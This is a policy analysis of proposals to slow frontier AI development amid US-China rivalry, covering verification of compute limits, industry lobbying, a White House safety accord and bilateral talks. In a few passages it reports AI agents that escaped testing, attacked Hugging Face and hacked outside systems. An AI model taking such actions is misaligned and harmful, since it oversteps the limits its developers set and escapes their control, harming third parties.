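American progress may already be much faster than China's. METR found that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled, so halving it would only return the company to its earlier pace. If Chinese developers have not sped up similarly, they might gain nothing from an American slowdown of that size.

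*America First* also suggests that American developers could slow only their public releases while continuing to advance internally. Chinese developers would then have less to copy, and the United States would keep its lead. In the example, full-speed research with half-speed releases would increase the lead to 7.2 months after a year at a share of 20%, and to 10.8 months at 80%. But this approach gives up most of the safety benefit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an unreleased model, and automated research takes place inside the companies.

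### How much of China's progress depends on American models?

Nobody has measured how much of each foreign model comes from the public abilities of American ones, and *America First* proposes that someone do so. It relies mostly on social media posts, including a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech, and calls its own argument speculation.

From 2023, Chinese models stayed about seven months behind American ones on average, although their developers had far fewer chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If the Chinese company kept pace, its own slower research would explain only 53% of its progress, and the other 47% would have to come from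 somewhere else.

That 47% is better treated as an upper limit on *d* than as an estimate of it. Some of it may come from Chinese teams' own more efficient methods, and some from published research that would remain available during a slowdown. Even if all of it came from American models, it would fall slightly short of the 50% needed in the example. The calculation also depends on Parrack's conversion of compute into speed, which may not fit earlier years well.

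Z.ai's delays after American companies improved their defenses against distillation suggest some dependence on it. But Chinese developers' access to rented chips was also under threat, and American research was speeding up, so the wider gap this autumn cannot be attributed to those defenses alone.

If American labs slowed down, only the part of China's progress that comes from new American models or ideas would automatically slow too. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia depends on American technology, but those chips would work just as fast if OpenAI slowed down. Gan's figure of 81% for diffusion follows from an assumption about catch-up time, not from a measurement.

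### Can compute make up for a smaller lead?

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead even if China copies little, because its main advantage is compute. By his count, it has nine times as much compute as China, while Epoch AI's figure for installed chips is about seven times.

On his figures, an American developer could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used 57% of its compute for research, twice as much as the Chinese company, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast as its rival's and its lead would grow. A cap on research compute could therefore leave the American developer slower than it is now but still faster than its rival.

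Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still put nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces as China. Parrack calculates that the ratio would rise to 17 if China put half of its compute into research and one American developer matched that amount. If three American developers each matched it, the ratio would be 15.

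He also argues that pacing may not slow development much, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. More careful work might have avoided some of these problems. Pacing would, he adds, give developers time to protect their models from spies. A country six months ahead can lose its whole lead overnight if a rival steals the weights.

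The security argument is the stronger of the two, provided that developers use the time to improve security. The claim about setbacks rests mainly on OpenAI's losses during one summer. OpenAI reached its current position despite those losses, so they do not show that a slower company would have got there sooner.

### How China could still get ahead

Opponents of a slowdown can accept much of this and still think the risk too great. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and several of the reasons behind it are serious.

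Chinese developers do original work, so they do not have to wait for the next American model to make progress. The gap was also narrowing on some measures before the autumn, including AISI's tests of hacking. A lead of only a few months could disappear during a slowdown before anyone had measured the change.

Parrack suggests that China could also respond by pooling its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American developers shared a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project. By his conversion from compute to research speed, each developer's research at full speed would be only about a third faster than the Chinese project's, which would leave little room to slow down. There is no sign of such pooling yet, but an American slowdown would make it more attractive.

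Gains from AI-assisted research make any mistake more serious. In January, Amodei warned that whoever leads in powerful AI could use each generation to build the next and become very hard to catch. If China reached that stage first, the United States might not be able to recover by lifting its limits on the pace of development. The same process favors countries with more compute, because they need chips to run large numbers of AI researchers. Under tight chip controls, compounding progress would favor the United States even after it had used up some of its lead, but the danger would be much greater if those controls failed.

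The risk of secret development is harder to address. A Chinese company could publish modest models and keep a better one for its own research or for the state, and American officials might continue a slowdown because the gap between published models looked safe. American companies already use models internally for weeks before releasing them, so Chinese officials have the same reason to distrust an American promise to slow down.

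How much a Chinese lead would matter is a separate dispute. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and how that lead would turn into military domination. A brief Chinese advantage in general-purpose models would be far less dangerous than a lasting one in self-improving AI.

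The figures support a mild slowdown by the United States alone, especially one that caps research compute well above China's level, but not a long slowdown. The United States might keep its lead through an extra year of delay if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, but relying on this would be a gamble because nobody knows how much it does.

### What a joint slowdown would need

Some researchers think even two extra years would be too few. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a deal with China is probably necessary. The group proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race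 anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

Any deal would need a way to catch cheating. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who argued in June for a temporary slowdown, expect cheating to be harder to catch than in traditional arms control, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026).

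Chips are the easiest thing to count, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in training. To reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and a run ten times as large would need about 320,000 for the same period.

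Current chip counts are too rough to rule out a secret project of that size. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 40 of the smaller runs at once, or four of the larger ones. Inspectors would need chipmakers' sales records, serial numbers and the right to check that chips are where their owners say they are.

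Large data centers are easier to find. Including servers and cooling, 32,000 H100s draw roughly 45 megawatts and 320,000 draw about 450 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal sites of that size, though a developer might split a project among several smaller ones.

Finding a data center does not show what it is used for. An agreement to pace research would have to distinguish research from serving customers, since both countries would want to keep selling AI, but the two can look alike from outside. Hammond notes that the latest abilities came mostly from long post-training on older clusters, without huge new training runs. During much of that training, the model generates answers and receives scores for them, which uses chips much as answering customers does. Inspectors would therefore need meters on the chips or reliable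 records of each job, and a way to check samples of the work without copying the model.

They would also need access to people. Embedded evaluators come closest to this today, and Amodei, who compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, calls them the key to verifying any promise to pace. These evaluators could already check simple commitments such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. But verifying a limit on research compute would require checking how a company divides its chips, and Anthropic dropped such a check from METR's assessment this autumn.

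The United States and China have no comparable arrangement. Tencent and DeepSeek have let outsiders test particular models, which is very different from admitting foreign inspectors. Inspectors who could tell how fast a company's research was going would probably also learn some of its methods, so each government would see them as possible spies. In September, the two countries agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised. The hotline could help in an emergency, but neither government could use it to measure how fast the other country's research is going.

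The United States could tolerate imperfect verification. Suppose both countries agreed to work at half speed and China secretly returned to full speed, gaining half a month on the United States each month. If American inspectors noticed after three months, a six-month lead would have shrunk to 4.5. The lead gives Washington some protection against slow detection, though less and less as AI speeds up research. China has no such protection, because if the United States cheated for the same three months, China would be 7.5 months behind and might never catch up. Beijing therefore has reason to demand stricter inspections than Washington needs, and it has little reason to trust the offer when Amodei wants to tighten chip controls during the talks.

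### Doubts about the companies' motives

A limit on every developer's speed appeals most to the developer in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition can produce the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Quartz had similarly read the January essay as an attempt to present Anthropic as the only company worrying openly about a gold rush it was helping to lead.

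Others suspect that Anthropic wants rules its competitors would struggle to meet. In August, David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the notoriously slow state offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. In China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight developers, whom tighter chip controls would hurt.

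Commercial interest does not fully explain support for the call. Altman and Musk backed it even though Anthropic was ahead of them, but they may have hoped a slowdown would hold Anthropic back. Many of the employees who signed the July letter held shares that would probably lose value if their companies slowed down. The lawmakers behind the three state laws on frontier models had no stake in Anthropic's success, and they also urged developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

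The companies' past promises are a better reason for doubt. In an August letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling or delay new models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Meta and OpenAI had made similar promises in 2025, and Sanders argued that it was time to keep them. OpenAI locked down Astra after rating it "Critical", but Altman made clear that he still meant to release it soon.

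Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The 14-day wait does little to support that claim, because the company can sell a new model during the wait and use its older ones for research. A binding limit on research compute, checked by outsiders and strictest for the company with the most chips, would be a much bigger sacrifice for Anthropic and harder to dismiss as self-interest.

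## How have policymakers and researchers received the race framing?

Critics suspect AI companies of self-interest both when they oppose regulation and when they call for caution. American companies have used rivalry with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. More recently, critics have accused companies that call for caution of trying to protect their sales from cheap Chinese models. Officials have trouble judging either accusation because they get much of their information about frontier AI from the companies themselves.

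### China as a lobbying argument

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" that had different rules. Transformer contrasts this warning with his visit to Beijing two years earlier, when he jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

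In 2024, the argument became a campaign slogan against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, points out that opponents also made ordinary economic arguments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, so it is unclear how much the China argument contributed to the veto.

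OpenAI has used the race framing mostly to ask for government help. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked them for billions of dollars. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. Abiri quotes its warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's comments likewise described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy.

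Other companies and officials have cited China in support of very different requests.

| Who cited China | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | More research funding, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Anthropic | Tighter export controls on chips |
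| Nvidia | Looser export controls on chips |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI, and fewer copyright limits on training data |
| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, 2025 | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |

Nvidia and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from the US-China rivalry about selling chips to China, and each conclusion suits the company's business. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them. Agreeing that the United States should stay ahead of China therefore does little to determine policy.

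The companies have also spent money to promote the argument. Meta has set up two super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched another, Leading the Future, in August 2025. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

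Lobbyists seem to think the race framing works. Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulation change their position when he brings up China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, told Responsible Statecraft that very experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works".

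Spending on the China argument is indirect evidence that it persuades, since people also spend money on arguments that fail. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws since the SB 1047 campaign. The argument may have helped weaken these laws, but it did not stop them from passing.

The argument has also come up repeatedly in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, calls it "AI nationalism". Industry witnesses linked American values to lightly regulated AI, and several senators then did the same. Altman linked both to the success of small businesses. The analysis finds this contradictory because the largest technology companies buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders.

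One speaker at the hearings instead cautioned senators against adopting "regulations that China has put in place". On this view, a safety rule is objectionable because it resembles a Chinese one, even if it does not slow AI development. American opponents of regulation can therefore cite China both as a competitor without comparable rules and as a warning about what rules lead to.

### The study of the race story

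In a paper that Rendall and colleagues cite as *When the chips are down*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Hashim and Liu traced how technology companies used the race with China in their lobbying, through newspaper ads, policy papers and congressional testimony. Much of the Transformer article comes from this research. The article then compares the companies' story with China's official plans, investment and public debate.

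One article found that the AI industry had used the race framing to pursue export controls, military partnerships and looser regulation. It accepts that some people who use the framing have sincere and legitimate concerns, but argues that it misrepresents China's aims, crowds out better policies and makes international cooperation harder.

This kind of research can show who used the argument and what they stood to gain, but not what officials would have done without it. The October 2022 chip controls cost American chipmakers sales, which makes them a difficult case for the claim that Silicon Valley "sold" Washington the race. Transformer traces the controls partly to officials with backgrounds in research institutes, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Industry still had some influence, since Matheny had also worked for the National Security Commission on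 AI, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired.

Transformer has a possible conflict of interest too. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organizations that shaped the Biden administration's approach and has close links with Anthropic. The article discloses these ties and criticizes both the administration's approach and Anthropic's part in it, so the funding does not seem to have softened its conclusions.

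Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison fits forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do, because outsiders cannot examine unreleased models. It fits claims about China's present abilities less well. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, as government testers in Britain and the United States have done, so exaggerations about those models are fairly easy to expose.

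### Is there one race?

Many researchers object to the idea of a single race with one winner. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that China was more focused on several other AI races, including one to make models more efficient.

One contributor to *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, ChinaFile's June collection of expert comments, thought national rivalry was most genuine in military uses of AI, most of which do not exist yet. The contributor considered any national lead in AGI speculative, and doubted that a small lead on some measure necessarily matters in practice or that one company's advantage always benefits its country.

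*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews the academic and policy literature that compares the rivalry to the Cold War, and identifies many ways to challenge the comparison. People can challenge it without believing that China is harmless. A country can be a serious rival in cyber operations even if it is not trying to build superintelligence, and the two problems call for different policies.

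Other experts share Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that talk of a race could create one, and they said so in an essay collection that Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) published in June. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that they also feared such talk would narrow governments' choices and endanger the values the competition is supposed to protect. They include a former industry insider, Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy.

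Another ChinaFile contributor described the race as real but largely following American priorities. The contributor wrote that all the Chinese developers started to pursue coding ability after Anthropic identified coding as the key to AI that improves itself. "All" may be an exaggeration, but Kimi K3's strength at coding is consistent with the claim. If Chinese developers do copy American goals as well as American models, a visible change in American priorities could influence them without a treaty.

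### Do safety warnings protect American sales?

Companies that emphasize danger face the opposite accusation. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American developers were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models eroded their commercial advantage.

There is good evidence of the commercial pressure. The food delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider but use Chinese open-weight models for routine analysis, according to Fortune (2026). Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) cites a spring report in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models. Downloads alone bring a developer no revenue, but each company that runs a free model may be one less customer for a paid one.

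Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, turned this into a broader case against the September calls for a slowdown. It made three main points:

- Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a share offering. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the call could make slower revenue growth look like responsible leadership.
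- Anthropic had agreed to buy enormous amounts of compute, including $45 billion worth from Nscale and about $1.25 billion worth a month from SpaceX. Global Times regards this as the behavior of a company that is speeding up.
- Required tests and audits would cost newer and smaller competitors more than established companies, which can absorb the expense.

The compute contracts are weaker evidence of insincerity than they appear, because a company that slowed its research would still need chips to serve customers and could use more of them for safety work. The point about smaller competitors depends on how lawmakers write the rules. The three American state laws largely spare start-ups, but they do apply to a large Chinese developer that sells in those states.

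The timing of the warnings also weakens the simplest form of the accusation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because the pace of progress there alarmed them, years before Chinese open-weight models threatened anyone's sales, so competition from China cannot have caused their concern, though it may influence which remedies they promote. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation deserve more skepticism because they would mainly affect Anthropic's competitors, whereas outside evaluators and limits on research would constrain Anthropic itself.

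Those who accuse others of self-interest also have interests of their own. David Sacks, whom Transformer lists as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, called the slowdown proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape rules for its own benefit. Global Times, which has an obvious reason to promote Chinese models, reported that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which would have raised costs for the companies that use them. Since almost everyone in the dispute stands to gain or lose money, independent tests, such as those by Britain's AI Security Institute, are a better guide to who is right than motive.

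### Trump's answer and the White House Accord

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown a day after it appeared, but he did not reject every safety measure. On September 13 he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Chen reported that Trump also dismissed critics of AI as "very negative forces" but said he wanted to put "guardrails" in place.

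After the summit with Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". He named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Prosecutors can punish a company that breaks an existing law, but usually only after the harm has happened.

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with company leaders Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the new term instead of "AI."

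The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also tries to keep its models from hacking other systems.
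2. **An internal checking team.** Staff make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors oversee the other three layers and receive reports from them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text allows that governments may eventually make the measures law, but it creates no legal duties itself. Trump called it "morally binding".

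The United States will probably lose little of its lead under the accord, because none of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company develops models. The accord also applies to the main American developers at once, so none of them loses much ground to the others by complying. For the same reasons, it does little to relieve the pressure on companies to race. An auditor might conclude that a company's controls had failed, but the company would decide how to respond.

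Events on the day of the signing illustrated this problem. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer would produce more warnings of that kind. Whether anyone acts on them would depend on how willing the board committee, the fourth layer, is to overrule executives.

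The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Huang rejected the idea of a trade-off, saying that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". Newsweek argued that morality was a poor basis for regulating such a powerful technology, and suggested that few people associate corporate boardrooms with morality (summarized in *Media Monitor*, 2026).

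The deadlines agreed on December 3 made the accord somewhat more concrete. If the companies hire outside auditors by the end of the month, they will do so a year before Illinois begins to require audits, though the accord lacks the state's legal penalties.

### Congress agrees on the rival but not on the rules

Many members of both parties accept the race framing. At a House hearing on competition with China, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI". According to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked the witnesses about the trade-off between safety and speed.

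In September, Newsweek reported that competition with China was producing an unusually broad consensus on AI legislation in Congress. Members have not agreed on what the legislation should require. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead the effort to regulate AI safety. He accepted the need for guardrails to keep AI from running out of control, but warned that losing the American edge to China would be a "national security threat".

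Others have tried to write rules. A bipartisan draft bill from June would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, they would have to:

- publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and decisions about deployment
- publish a safety report before deploying each new frontier model
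- report accidents to CAISI, the government's testing center
- undergo audits by independent organizations that CAISI has licensed

These duties closely resemble those in the state laws, so a company that opposes only the patchwork of state laws should be willing to accept a single national version. If a company also opposes the draft, it probably objects to the requirements themselves.

The bill has also met resistance from people whose main concern is not China. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called letting a federal law override state AI laws a "non-starter". A lawmaker can want the United States to win an AI race and still want states to write their own rules.

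The race framing can also make a proposal politically damaging to support before Congress has debated its merits. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Some conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who heads the Meta-funded American Edge Project, described a Chinese propaganda campaign against American data centers and said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Neither criticism addressed whether cooperation would make AI safer.

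Advocates of lighter regulation have also cited new Chinese models to support their case. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* claimed that China had "nearly caught up" and argued that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 should jolt the United States out of its "fashionable AI fears". Most tests at the time put the best Chinese models several months behind, and the gap appears to have widened since.

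However, a wider US lead has not made opponents of slowing AI development more willing to slow down. They argue that the United States cannot risk slowing down when China seems close, and that it should protect its lead when it is well ahead, as Trump said in September that it was. Because they support the same policy whatever the size of the lead, their argument cannot help officials decide how much safety work the lead allows time for.

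### Beijing's answer

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay on September 14. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Guo called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

Guo was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo rejected the part of the plan directed at China but did not address whether AI companies should slow down. The remarks also leave open how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits without tighter chip controls.

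Chinese commentators made the objection to unequal limits more explicit. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Global Times that Washington was putting the containment of China ahead of safety and long-term risks because it feared being overtaken. Xin also warned that AI governance should not become a way to "lock in existing technological advantages". This is a serious difficulty for any joint slowdown, because freezing progress in both countries would preserve the leader's advantage. If the leader also restricts the follower's access to chips, the follower has even less reason to agree.

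Xi has taken a more cautious public position on AI than Trump has. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said again during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These statements do not commit China to slower development, and Chinese leaders present safety and rapid progress as compatible, much as Huang did at the White House.

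### Talks between the two governments

Washington's alarm over Mythos Preview helped to restart official discussions of AI with Beijing. Earlier talks had produced little.

| Date | What the two governments did |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Held one round of AI talks in Geneva, without meaningful progress |
| Late 2024 | Declared in Lima that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Agreed at a summit in Beijing to resume talks on AI |
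| September 2026 | Agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue by November |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks show how quickly the American position changed. In the spring, during the dispute over Sanders's panel, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. At the May summit, he said the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would work out how to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, such as terrorist groups. Bessent still wanted the United States to lead, but he now saw some dangers that it could not handle alone.

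The September agreement was modest. Both governments promised a way to communicate about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's one-page statement gave few details. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills.

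The incident channel could still be useful, particularly if AI agents again break out of a test. If an American company's experimental agents attacked a Chinese bank the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake the attack for a deliberate American operation. A quick message that identified the agents and explained how to stop them could prevent retaliation. The American government could send that message only after the company told it about the escape, so the channel depends on prompt incident reporting at home.

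Critics doubt that broader talks will achieve much. According to one ChinaFile contributor, they worry that Beijing will use the meetings mainly to complain about export controls and that neither country could verify the other's promises. The contributor also notes that foreign ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. The delegates each government chooses may therefore be an early sign of how seriously it takes the new dialogue.

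The same contributor suggests starting with biological weapons, because neither government wants a terrorist group to use AI to make them. The two countries could agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to require safeguards in models that can answer advanced biology questions. Neither measure would require a country to reveal its research methods or slow development of its most capable models, so the governments could agree to them even if they still believed they were in a race.
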